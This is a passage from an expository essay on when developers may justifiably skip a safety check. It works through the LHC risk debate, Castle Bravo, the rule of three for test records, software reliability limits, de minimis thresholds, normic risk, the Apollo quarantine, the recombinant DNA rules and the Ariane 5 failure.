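- If they did not decay, they would probably keep their electric charge. Those made by cosmic rays would then be as dangerous as the collider's, and the Earth has survived them.
- If they were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

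Ord and colleagues praised this design because each layer guards against the failure of the one before, but they thought it was not enough. The accident would kill at least 6.5 billion people, so if society were willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths, the chance of a flaw in the safety case times the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the chance of a flaw were only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15%. They saw no argument for a figure that low and concluded that the safety report should not be the final word.

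This part of their paper is less convincing than the formula. Their opening example uses one in a thousand for the chance of catastrophe given a flaw, which would just pass the 0.15% test. They say the numbers are illustrative and nobody has much idea what the right value is. This uncertainty is a fair reason to ask for more work, but it is not evidence of danger.

Johnson adds a reason to doubt that the layers were fully independent. All five members of CERN's safety group came from its own Theory Division, and about half the world's particle physicists do research at CERN. One physicist who worked on a CERN safety report later called the reviews a "foregone conclusion" because the answer always relied on cosmic rays. Johnson does not claim that the LHC is dangerous. It has since run for years without harm, but we would expect that whether the risk was one in a million or one in a billion.

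### Two calculations about bombs

During the Second World War, physicists on the American atomic bomb project considered whether the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and start a reaction that spread through the atmosphere. They calculated that the reaction could not spread, because the heated air would radiate energy away faster than fusion supplied it. The first bomb exploded in July 1945, and the atmosphere did not ignite then or in any later test.

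Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954, exploded with a yield of 15 megatons. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives the predicted yield as five to six megatons, and Ord and colleagues give four to eight. In calculating the yield, the designers at Los Alamos expected the lithium-6 in the fuel, about 40% of its lithium, to feed the fusion reaction, but they wrongly treated the rest, which was lithium-7, as inert. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), they had made the same assumption about the next bomb in the series, Castle Romeo, which reached 11 megatons, triple its prediction.

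In the terms of *Probing the Improbable*, this was a failure of the model. The physicists understood the relevant theory but left out a reaction, and checking their arithmetic would not have revealed the omission. Like the physicists who were right about the atmosphere, they were experts in a hard science who knew that the stakes were high. Two cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that expertise and care are not enough to make the chance of a flaw negligible.

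The yield of the Castle Bravo test was less of a surprise than the usual account suggests. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, a history written for the US Department of Defense, report that the test's scientific staff had asked Los Alamos for an upper limit as well as a best estimate. Eleven days before the explosion, they received an answer that allowed for a yield of about 15 megatons. The rule for the test series was to protect equipment against the most probable yield and people against the maximum possible one. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had already set the distances for aircraft using a private upper limit above 15 megatons, and Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have saved lives.

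Fallout from the Castle Bravo test overexposed about 665 islanders to radiation, and a Japanese fisherman died. But Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the inhabited atolls would have been contaminated even at the predicted yield, because the height and shape of a mushroom cloud do not depend much on yield. The neglected lithium explains the size of the explosion better than the harm to the islanders.

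### Whether this reasoning forbids everything

Ord and colleagues argue that the formula does not forbid dropping a pencil, even though any argument may be flawed and so nobody can prove that dropping it will not destroy the world. They say there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do this, so holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, and the two possibilities cancel out. With the colliders, by contrast, physicists had described particular ways in which switching on the machine could lead to disaster.

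The reply works for pencils, but it relies on someone judging which mechanisms are plausible. An engineer who screens out a hazard too quickly could use the same reply to defend that decision.

Ord and colleagues also limit their point to very high stakes. They say that an extra one in a million chance of a billion deaths deserves attention, but an extra one in a million chance of a house fire does not. This assumes that the safety argument is unlikely to be flawed. Suppose the warehouse company's case for "no children on the floor" has a one in ten chance of being flawed, and that if it is, a child has a one in ten chance of getting in during a given year. The possibility of a flaw then adds a one in a hundred chance per year of a child getting in, which matters even though at most one child is in danger.

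*Probing the Improbable* does not claim that very small probabilities are always unknowable. Lottery organisers depend on odds below one in a million and get them right. Even a reader who is 90% sure that the paper's method is wrong, and that safety reports should be taken at face value, would still put the probability in the original example at about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure.

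### What a clean test record shows

Testing avoids some of these difficulties. If a robot has braked in 1,000 out of 1,000 tests, that result stands even if the theory behind its design was wrong. Working out how much this shows about the next run takes fairly simple mathematics.

Suppose each trial fails with the same probability p, and that the trials are independent. One trial passes with probability 1 − p, so all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a clean record would be a remarkable piece of luck. To find an upper bound at 95% confidence, look for the p at which the chance of a clean record falls to 5%:

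(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives:

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 1,000 such trials, the bound is 3 in 1,000. After 3 million it is one in a million, and reaching one in a billion would take 3 billion trials without a failure.

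A perfect robot and one that fails once in 10,000 runs will usually both have a clean record after 1,000 trials, and the rule gives both the same bound, so the bound is not an estimate of the failure rate. The 95% confidence level means that a system with a failure rate above 3/n would produce a clean record in n trials less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound.

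The rule applies to the company's premise about children as well as to its robot. Suppose the warehouse runs three shifts a day and has gone 1,000 shifts, nearly a year, without a child on the floor. If shifts are independent, the company can rule out a rate above 3 in 1,000 shifts, which still allows for a child on the floor about three times a year.

### Software that must almost never fail

In 1993 two papers applied this kind of reasoning to software that controls aircraft, reactors and other machines on which lives depend. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy on a test bench would run for about ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years, on average before failing. With 10,000 copies, the average wait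 for the first failure would be 114 years, but projects can rarely afford to test more than ten.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches much the same conclusion using Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with some belief and revises it as evidence comes in. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. The same observer would need to see a billion hours of failure-free testing to give even odds on another billion. Anyone who believes the program will run for a million hours without failing, after testing it for only 1,000, must have more or less believed this before the test.

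Good evidence from a source other than the test could justify such a belief. Both papers examine the likely sources and find them too weak.

Finding and fixing bugs brings diminishing returns, because the bugs that cause frequent failures turn up early and those that remain cause failures only rarely. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the total testing time was 22 times the expected running time before the next failure. After 130, it was 70 times. In some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

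A good record for the development method does not add much either. If a method has produced ultra-reliable software n times out of n, an observer with no prior opinion should put the probability that it will do so again at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the chance that the next product falls short is still one in twelve.

The most promising idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, at least two fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But separately written versions can share a flaw, just as two arguments can share a false premise. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One explanation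 is that some inputs are harder to handle correctly, so different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same ones.

Testing the versions together would not establish whether they fail independently. If two of them fail together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing will most likely show no joint failures. A team that took this as proof of independence could calculate a failure rate hundreds of times too low.

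Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either settle for more modest reliability or give up on measuring reliability by experiment, and found neither option appealing. Littlewood and Strigini thought that engineers might achieve ultra-high reliability but would not know it until the product had been in use for a very long time. They noted that aviation authorities certified critical software on evidence of good practice, without a reliability figure, because the authorities did not trust the available ways of estimating one. British nuclear guidelines barred analysts from assuming that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed greater reliability had to have separate protection as well.

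These limits vary between systems. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day, and testers can try an input in a tenth of a second, a test at the one in a billion level would take about 16 months. A flight computer receives ten or more inputs a second, so its testers cannot speed up testing this way. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini objected in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* to being cited for a fixed limit such as one in 10,000. They wrote that how low a probability anyone can show depends on the system and the evidence, though they still thought their main conclusion was right. IEC 61508, a widely used standard for safety-related electronics, also recognises the difficulty, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, but it highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level.

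### Whether the trials resemble use

All of these calculations assume that the trials resemble use. Littlewood and Strigini say that test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs the software will receive. An operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to convert a reliability figure measured in one environment into a figure for another. A thousand clean runs with adults in the robot's path give no bound on the probability of failure with children in its path, and a learned system may respond to new inputs in ways especially hard to foresee.

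Faster computers have made this assumption more important. By 2011 testers could run enormous numbers of tests in simulation, and Littlewood and Strigini observed that the main doubt was shifting to whether the simulation was faithful and whether the program that marked each result as right or wrong could be trusted.

The formula for argument error can put a rough size on this doubt. Suppose the robot passes 3 million simulated runs, and take the resulting bound of one in a million at face value. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the simulated warehouse differs from the real one in some way that matters, and that the robot would then fail once in a hundred runs:

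(0.99 × 10⁻⁶) + (0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁴

The probability of failure on a given run is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times the bound from the test record. Another 30 million simulated runs would barely change this figure, so the team would do better to spend a week comparing the simulation with the warehouse floor.

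## When leaving out the check is the right decision

Developers can be right to skip a check even when the hazard is possible. A simple rule from decision theory weighs the cost of a check against the loss it is likely to prevent. Run the check if:

p × d × L > c

- p is the probability that the hazard is real and will cause the loss if nobody finds it.
- d is the probability that the check finds it in time for somebody to act.
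- L is the size of the loss.
- c is the cost of the check.

The product on the left is the average loss that the check prevents. If it is smaller than c, running the check loses more than it saves.

### A constructed case: the emergency stop

Suppose the warehouse robot has sold well and thousands are now in use. An engineer wonders whether a software fault could disable the emergency stop on all of them at once. The injuries, the recall and the lost business would cost about $1 billion. A test would cost $50,000 and would have an 80% chance of finding the fault if it exists. The two sides balance when:

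p = c ÷ (d × L) = 50,000 ÷ (0.8 × 1,000,000,000) = 0.0000625

The test breaks even if the probability of the hazard is about one in 16,000. If the true probability is one in 10,000, the test prevents $80,000 of loss on average and the company should run it. At one in 100,000, it prevents only $8,000, which is less than the test costs.

So the company only has to decide whether its evidence supports a probability below 6 in 100,000, and doesn't need the exact figure. Experience alone won't show this, because by the rule of three the company would need about 48,000 comparable products with no such fault. An argument from the design might show it. For example, if the button cuts power to the motor through a wire that no software can affect, the hazard is impossible.

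But that argument may be flawed. A supplier may have rerouted the wire through a relay that software controls. If there is a 1% chance of such a flaw, and a 1% chance of the disaster given the flaw, p is one in 10,000 and the test is worth running. An electrician then spends a morning opening a few robots and tracing the wire, which cuts the chance of a flaw to one in 1,000. That brings p down to one in 100,000, so the company can skip the test and save $50,000.

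People can also disagree about p by much more than this. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers told the inquiry that they aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about one in 100 launches. The robot company would skip its test if it used the managers' figure, but under the engineers' figure the same test would prevent $8 million of loss on average.

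### What belongs in each term

The probability has to cover the whole period and the whole fleet. At a failure rate of one in ten million per robot per year, 20,000 robots running for ten years would have about a 2% chance of at least one failure.

The chance of detection matters just as much. If the test had only a 1% chance of finding the fault, the break-even probability would rise to one in 200, and the company could reasonably skip the test even for a hazard it thought fairly likely. It should then record that the test is poor, because if it writes "not credible", nobody will reconsider the hazard when somebody invents a better test. If the managers would ship the robot whatever the result, d is zero and the test is a waste of money.

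The cost of a test includes delay and false alarms. If the test wrongly reports a fault 5% of the time and each false alarm costs $1 million to investigate, false alarms add another $50,000 to the expected cost, which doubles the break-even probability.

#### Who bears the loss

A company with $10 million in assets cannot lose more than that. If it counts only its own losses, it will skip the test unless the probability of the hazard is above one in 160, whereas counting everyone's losses would lower that threshold to one in 16,000. Between those two probabilities, the company saves money by skipping the test and leaving other people in danger.

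Some philosophers think that harm to others should count for more than its value in money. In *Why De Minimis?* (2007), the legal scholar Matthew Adler discusses David McCarthy's version of this view, in which an action that puts others at risk of death needs benefits worth some multiple of the expected harm. With a multiple of ten, the robot company's break-even probability would fall to about 6 in a million. Imposing even a small risk can still be wrong on this view if the benefits are small too. Adler adds that people who bear a risk are compensated by what they gain from the risky activity, regardless of how their risk compares with everyone else's. Warehouse workers who get safer or better-paid jobs because of the robots therefore have some compensation, while a visiting child has none.

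#### Harm that nobody can undo

In 1946 a US appeals court overturned a lower court's refusal to halt coal mining that might make a railway line subside. It held that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds", a line Johnson cites in discussing dangerous experiments. Read literally, this makes L infinite, so any check that might save a life is justified, however burdensome.

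Hardly anybody gives a death infinite weight. Smith, in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, points out that a person who did could not drive to a pharmacy to cure a friend's headache, since any drive might kill somebody. It is more sensible to give irreversible harm a very large but finite weight. Irreversibility also affects when a fault has to be found. If a robot's fault would only damage shelving, a company can put ten robots to work, watch them and fix what goes wrong, but if the fault could kill someone, the company needs to find it before the robots start.

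#### Other things a check can find

A test sometimes finds a problem nobody had listed. If the emergency stop test had a one in 1,000 chance of exposing an unrelated fault that would have cost $50 million, that chance alone would be worth $50,000, enough to pay for the test. This benefit is hard to estimate, and anyone who favors a test can claim it. A record of what similar tests found would help to check such claims.

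#### A cheap test before a costly one

Skipping and running the full check are not the only choices. Suppose p is 2 in 100,000, so that the full test would prevent $16,000 of loss and is not worth $50,000. A quick test costs $2,000, responds to the fault 90% of the time if it is there, and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The company could run the full test only after an alarm:

Cost: 2,000 + (0.05 × 50,000) = $4,500

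Loss prevented: 0.00002 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 1,000,000,000 = $14,400

The pair of tests is worth running, although the full test alone is not. After an alarm, the probability of the fault is about 360 in a million, well above break-even. After a clear result, it is about 2 in a million, which gives the company a much better reason to leave out the full test than it had before.

### Ignoring everything below a threshold

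Estimating four quantities for every hazard is a lot of work, so a common shortcut is the *de minimis* principle, under which risks below some threshold may be ignored. IUPAC, the body that standardises chemical terms, puts the threshold at a probability of about one in 100,000 or one in a million in its glossary entry *risk de minimis*.

US regulators use such thresholds widely, according to Adler. The Food and Drug Administration licenses certain carcinogenic food additives if they add no more than one in a million to a heavy consumer's lifetime risk of cancer. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration does not regulate a workplace carcinogen if the added risk over a working life is substantially below one in 1,000. These limits differ widely, although both agencies claim to be disregarding small risks.

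As an argument for leaving out a check, the principle has the following steps:

1. Some probabilities are so low that anyone may ignore a hazard below them.
2. Analysts can say where this threshold lies.
3. The probability of this hazard is below the threshold.
4. The developers may therefore leave the hazard unchecked.

#### Where the threshold lies

The philosopher Martin Peterson examined three proposals in 2002 and rejected them all. *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2020) starts from his analysis.

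One proposal was to ignore risks below a fixed probability, such as one in a million. Peterson found this arbitrary, because nobody can say why a risk of one in a million matters and a slightly smaller one does not. Another was to ignore man-made risks no greater than the natural risk of the same kind. But some natural risks, such as radon gas in houses, are serious, and some man-made risks have no natural counterpart.

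The remaining proposal was to ignore a risk if scientists could never establish afterwards whether it had caused harm. Peterson objected with an example from Sven Ove Hansson, in which three substances each add half a percentage point to a person's risk of death. If the background risk is near zero, investigators can identify the victims. If it is 1%, they can tell statistically that deaths have increased, but not who died of the exposure. If it is 10%, they cannot distinguish the extra deaths from random variation. The substances are equally dangerous and differ only in how easily investigators can detect the deaths they cause.

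Peterson concluded that the threshold for a negligible risk exists but is vague, much as there is no exact height at which a person becomes tall. He thought nobody would doubt that a lifetime risk of one in a trillion is negligible. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that whether it is negligible depends on how many people face the risk. In an imaginary population of 10²⁰ people, a one in a trillion risk would kill 100 million.

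If the threshold depends on the number of people exposed, somebody has to decide which people to count. Suppose a chemical gives each person in 5,000 towns of 1,000 people a one in a million chance of death. A council that considers only its own town expects 0.001 deaths and may dismiss the risk, but the expected number across all the towns is five. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that only the wider view is acceptable, since at least one death is nearly certain. But a regulator who applied that view fully would have to consider everyone affected, now and later, together with the other chemicals that people will introduce. No real regulator can do that, and trying to would use up the effort the threshold is meant to save.

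#### Whether any risk is small enough to ignore

Lundgren and Stefánsson also argue against the first step. They imagine an analyst who has to rank paints for a playground by health risk alone. Two paints are identical except that one contains a chemical that very slightly raises the risk of cancer in children with a rare condition. If the analyst ignores this tiny risk, the two paints rank equally. Yet the paint without the chemical is plainly better, because it is never worse and might spare a child from cancer.

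This is a good objection to ignoring small risks when avoiding them is free, but not to skipping an expensive check. Under the rule above, the break-even probability falls to zero as the cost falls to zero, so the analyst would pick the harmless paint, and the robot company could still skip the check and save its $50,000.

A threshold can still be useful for sorting a long list of hazards if somebody derives it from the costs. If no hazard on the list could cause a loss above $1 million, and no available check costs less than $1,000, then no separate check is worth running for a hazard with a probability below one in 1,000. Adler accepts that cut-offs of this general kind might be justified for people with limited time and attention, but he found in 2007 that nobody had a good method for telling which ones were.

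Others are more favourable to the de minimis principle. Mumpower (1986), in *An Analysis of the de minimis Strategy for Risk Management*, expected the strategy to be beneficial or harmless in most cases, but warned that the threshold people apply can differ greatly from the one they state. Aven and Seif (2022), in *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, defended it as a tool for practical risk analysis. Two critics of the principle, Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), replied in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*

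#### Whether the hazard is below the threshold

An estimate of one in a billion does not put a hazard below the threshold if the estimate is a guess. In *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, Carter and Peterson describe a substance with an estimated cancer risk of one in a billion, but only a 1% chance that the estimate is correct. They say it would be ridiculous to call this risk negligible, but show that it is hard to state a rule that explains why.

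Multiplying the estimated risk by the analysts' confidence in that estimate gives one in a hundred billion. This method makes the risk shrink as the analysts become less confident, which is absurd. Setting separate limits for risk and confidence also fails, because a far smaller risk would be rejected if the analysts were slightly less confident about it.

The argument-error formula avoids the absurd result by including the 99% chance that the estimate is wrong, but the analysts then need a figure for the risk if it is wrong, and they often have none.

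### Dividing a hazard into small pieces

Suppose analysts list a thousand ways in which the emergency stop could fail, each with a probability of one in ten million. A team that ignores hazards below one in a million will drop them all. But the probabilities add up, as they do for the pipe welds in a reactor. If no two of the failures can happen together, the chance that one of them happens is one in 10,000, which is above the company's break-even probability of 6 in 100,000. This can happen without dishonesty, because thorough analysts naturally divide hazards finely and so can exclude a hazard that a cruder list would have kept. *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* noted that the adding up of multiple risks had received too little attention.

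Smith gives the example of a man who wants to drill into a wall in an area where one house in 10,000 has asbestos in its walls. Half of those houses contain blue asbestos and half contain brown, which are equally harmful in the example. If he ignores risks below one in 15,000, he must consider asbestos if he treats it as a single hazard, but he may ignore it if he lists the colours separately, since each has a probability of one in 20,000.

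Requiring everyone to divide the outcomes as finely as possible does not help. Smith notes that the man could distinguish millions of outcomes by the exact mixture of dust the drill releases. Each would be below the threshold, including the harmless ones, so he would have nothing left to base a decision on.

An ordinary calculation of expected loss avoids this, because the total is the same however the hazard is divided. It makes sense to group hazards by the check that would find them. If one $50,000 test covers all thousand failures of the emergency stop, it prevents $80,000 of loss and the company should run it. If each failure needs its own $50,000 test, each test prevents only $80 of loss and the company should skip them all. It would still have a one in 10,000 chance of losing $1 billion, so it might do better to change the design.

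### Possibilities that people may properly ignore

Philosophers who study knowledge have a related problem. In 1970 Fred Dretske described a zoo visitor who sees striped animals in an enclosure marked "Zebras". The visitor seems to know that they are zebras, yet has done nothing to rule out that they are mules cleverly painted by the staff. Dretske answered that knowledge requires evidence against only the relevant alternatives, and painted mules are not relevant on an ordinary day at the zoo.

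In 1996, David Lewis developed this idea into rules about which possibilities people may properly ignore. One rule is that nobody may properly ignore a possibility that is actually the case. An engineer can't apply this rule in advance, but it means that if a child does get onto the warehouse floor, it was never proper to ignore that possibility, however reasonable the decision seemed. Lewis also held that people may ignore fewer possibilities when a mistake would be disastrous, and that if one possibility can't properly be ignored, neither can others that closely resemble it. This last rule would stop an analyst from dismissing blue and brown asbestos separately.

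Lewis's rule that a possibility becomes relevant as soon as people pay attention to it fits hazard analysis badly. It would oblige an engineer who writes down a hazard to rule it out, while a colleague who never thought of the hazard would have no such obligation.

In *Relevance and Risk*, Gardiner replaces the usual view that the strength of evidence is a numerical probability with an account based on relevant alternatives. She applies the same idea to standards of proof in court in *The Reasonable and the Relevant*. On this approach, a reviewer at the warehouse would consider the ways a child could get in and ask which of them the evidence rules out. A locked gate and a guard rule out a child wandering in from the street, but not the cleaner's daughter, whom the guard knows. A hundred more shifts without incident would improve the statistics but still not rule out that possibility.

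The approach is a good guide to what evidence to look for, but not to how much effort to put into getting it, so the developers still need the decision rule.

### Unlikely and abnormal

Smith suggests that people sometimes ignore a risk because the harm would be abnormal, whatever its probability. Most people would drive to the pharmacy for a friend's headache, but almost nobody would get the painkillers by entering an innocent person in a lottery that kills the holder of one ticket, even if there were so many tickets that doing so was less likely to cause a death than the drive.

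Smith says the difference is whether the death would need a special explanation. A fatal drive would need one, such as failed brakes or a driver who faints. Drawing the losing ticket would not, because one ticket had to come up and it could as easily be that one as any other. He calls risk in this sense *normic*. An outcome has a low normic risk if a lot would have to go wrong to produce it. In his theory, people may ignore outcomes that are abnormal enough and weigh the rest by their probability.

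This also solves the asbestos problem. Smith gives each outcome a degree of abnormality, starting from 0 for normal events. For two outcomes A and B:

abnormality (A or B) = the lower of abnormality (A) and abnormality (B)

"A or B" can never be more normal than both A and B, so however a hazard that matters is divided into parts, at least one of those parts matters too.

The same formula produces the theory's worst result, as Smith himself points out. Suppose twenty supports hold up a damaged roof, which falls if any of them fails. Each failure would be abnormal, so by the formula a collapse is equally abnormal and people may ignore it. But if each support independently has a 1% chance of failing, the roof has an 18% chance of collapsing. Smith leaves the problem open. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) make three further arguments against the theory in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility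 Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, and Smith answers them in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*.

The theory has a more basic limitation for engineers, because machines with many parts often fail through abnormal events. Smith's own example of something abnormal is brake failure, and a car maker that ignored it would be negligent.

When developers consider leaving out a safety check because they expect no child to reach the robot, it helps to ask what would have to go wrong for a child to reach it. They can then list the ways this could happen, including a guard making an exception for a friend, and judge how probable each one is.

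### How much evidence a mistake demands

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot accept a hypothesis without judging how bad it would be to be wrong. A manufacturer should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of such errors *inductive risk*. Richard Jeffrey objected that scientists need not accept anything, because they can report a probability and let others decide. Rudner had already pointed out that settling on a probability also means accepting something.

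Screening out a hazard fits Rudner's description well, because the analyst accepts that the hazard will not occur and colleagues at later stages see no probability. An analyst who does report a probability still has to decide which data to include and when to stop looking.

Heather Douglas, whom Price quotes, contrasts how emergency rooms and criminal courts handle errors. An emergency room admits many people who turn out to be healthy so that it misses as few heart attacks as possible. A criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Each sets its standard of evidence according to which mistake is worse.

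Price argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. The decision rule gives the same result, since multiplying L by a thousand divides the break-even probability by a thousand. His essay is about the fear that artificial intelligence could destroy humanity, and he suggests the rate of serious airline accidents, about one in ten million flights, as a very rough upper limit on acceptable risk. He puts the burden of proof on those who want to dismiss the danger.

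One objection is that anyone could then block anything by describing a big enough disaster. Price concedes this in general and would rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. He thinks the objection does not apply to AI, where the probabilities experts claim are far from tiny. The decision rule for checks also requires a reasonable d, so even a terrifying hazard does not justify a test that could not detect it.

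People also disagree about how bad a loss would be. Carter and Peterson imagine a building project that threatens a species of salmon in Alaska. The environmental regulator considers the loss grave and would stop the work on a little evidence of danger, while the construction company considers it minor and would want much more evidence. Averaging their views won't settle the disagreement, because each side has an interest in its answer regardless of the real damage. The same conflict arises inside a company if the team that pays for a check also decides how much evidence is needed to skip it. Someone who gains nothing from either answer should estimate the loss.

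### The end of the lunar quarantine

When the first astronauts returned from the Moon in 1969, NASA isolated them for about three weeks in case they had brought back an organism that could harm life on Earth. It did the same after Apollo 12 and Apollo 14, then dropped the precaution for Apollo 15 in 1971.

The premise was that nothing lives on the Moon. Scientists had good reason to believe this before anyone landed, because the surface has no air or liquid water and receives intense ultraviolet light. Samples from the missions then provided direct evidence. Laboratory staff in Houston tried to grow organisms from them and failed. They also exposed mice, fish, insects and plants to lunar material and found no sign of infection. Chemists detected only traces of carbon compounds.

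None of the nine quarantined astronauts caught a lunar disease, but that rules out only an infection rate above roughly 30%. The case for dropping the quarantine depended on the samples and on the physics of the lunar surface, which is much the same across landing sites. These two kinds of evidence were unlikely to be wrong for the same reason.

The quarantine was also a poor check. The Apollo 11 crew opened their hatch at sea before putting on isolation suits, so lunar dust could have reached the ocean before the quarantine began. With a low p and a low d, NASA had a strong case for stopping the quarantine, even though the worst possible loss was enormous. The case was weakest for deep samples. Later crews drilled two to three metres down, deeper than anyone had sampled when NASA made its decision, though nobody had a specific reason to expect life there.

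### The easing of the recombinant DNA rules

In the early 1970s biologists learned to insert DNA from one organism into another. Some feared that bacteria with foreign genes might spread cancer or start an epidemic. In 1974 leading researchers called for a pause on certain experiments, and in 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions. The US National Institutes of Health issued strict guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them at the end of 1978.

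Much of the evidence for relaxing the safety rules on recombinant DNA research concerned a single host, K-12, a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Researchers fed it to volunteers and confirmed that, after decades in the laboratory, it survived poorly in the human gut. After specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, their chairman reported that they agreed inserting DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen. NIH scientists also tested something close to a worst case by putting the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into K-12 and giving mice the living bacteria. The mice did not become infected.

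There was strong evidence that K-12 would not cause an epidemic. The feeding studies, the biology of infection and the polyoma experiment supported this conclusion in different ways, and the experiment could have shown that the fear was justified. The evidence was weaker on whether K-12 might pass its new genes to hardier bacteria, or make a laboratory worker ill without starting an epidemic. Some scientists at Falmouth thought the chairman's summary made the agreement sound broader than it was.

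NIH relaxed the rules in stages, most of all for work with E. coli K-12 and a few other well-studied hosts, and kept a committee to review the rest. A laboratory that wanted to use a hardier bacterium could not rely on the K-12 results.

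## Engineering cases where the premise stopped holding

The relaxed rules for recombinant DNA specified which bacteria they covered. Engineers do not always state the limits of a judgement so clearly. They may conclude that a hazard cannot occur, and when somebody later changes the system or learns something new, nobody checks whether the premise still holds.

The premise stopped holding in four cases, and something different changed in each. European engineers reused old software in a new rocket. A Canadian maker of radiotherapy machines removed a protection that had been hiding software faults. Boeing extended an airliner's flight-control function to new conditions. At the Fukushima nuclear power plant, the evidence about tsunamis changed while the plant stayed much as it was.

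### Reuse in a new system: Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, the European Space Agency's new rocket, took off from French Guiana. About 40 seconds into the flight sequence it veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to a single number that grew too large for the format the software stored it in. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, estimates that the accident cost about $370 million and caused a year's delay.

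An inertial reference system measured the rocket's attitude and movement and passed the results to the main computer, which steered by swivelling the engine nozzles. The rocket carried two, with identical hardware and software, so one could take over if the other failed. Their design was practically the same as on Ariane 4, an older rocket still flying at the time.

#### Seven variables, four protected

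The hazard was an overflow. At several points the software converted a number from a long format to a short one. According to Le Lann, the fatal conversion turned a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. A larger value causes an error, and programmers can protect the conversion with extra code that catches and handles it.

The engineers went through every operation that could cause such an error and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three unprotected because they reasoned that these were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. They didn't protect all seven because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80% of its capacity. Le Lann asks where the 80% came from and what it was supposed to guarantee.

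One of the three was the horizontal bias, a value that depends on how fast the rocket is moving sideways. The premise was that this value would stay within the limit for as long as the software was calculating it.

The program that calculated this value was needed only on the ground, where it worked out which way was down and which way was north. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that, if the countdown stopped in its last seconds, the launch team could restart it without repeating the alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board presumes they thought it unwise to change software that worked well. That worry is fair, because any change can introduce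 a new fault. Le Lann replies that bug-free software is no good if it doesn't do what the new rocket needs.

#### What happened in flight

Ariane 5 accelerated harder than Ariane 4 at the start, and its horizontal velocity built up five times as fast. If the horizontal bias rose in proportion, even a fourfold margin on Ariane 4 would have been too small for Ariane 5. The bias passed the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off, ten seconds before the alignment program was due to stop.

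The specification required the computer to shut down after any error of this kind. The backup shut down first, and the active computer, running the same software, shut down less than a tenth of a second later. The active computer also sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The main computer then swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces broke the rocket apart.

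The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board blames the shutdown rule on a habit in the Ariane programme of planning only for random hardware faults. An identical spare can take over after a random fault, but it doesn't help with a design fault because it has the same fault.

#### The tests nobody ran

Two tests could have exposed the error. In one, the supplier would have put the inertial reference system on a turntable and fed it simulated accelerometer signals for an Ariane 5 flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board states that this would have revealed the failure. But the project partners had jointly agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification, so the supplier's tests against it never covered that flight path. The supplier did test the unit in harsher environmental conditions than those expected on Ariane 5.

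The other opportunity came in the simulations of complete flights. The project had planned to include the real inertial reference systems, but in 1992 it decided to use software stand-ins instead. The board accepts that the reasons were technically valid, but objects that it was risky to assume that separate tests, or earlier use on Ariane 4, had already validated the equipment. After the accident, investigators ran the real software with the recorded trajectory and reproduced the failure.

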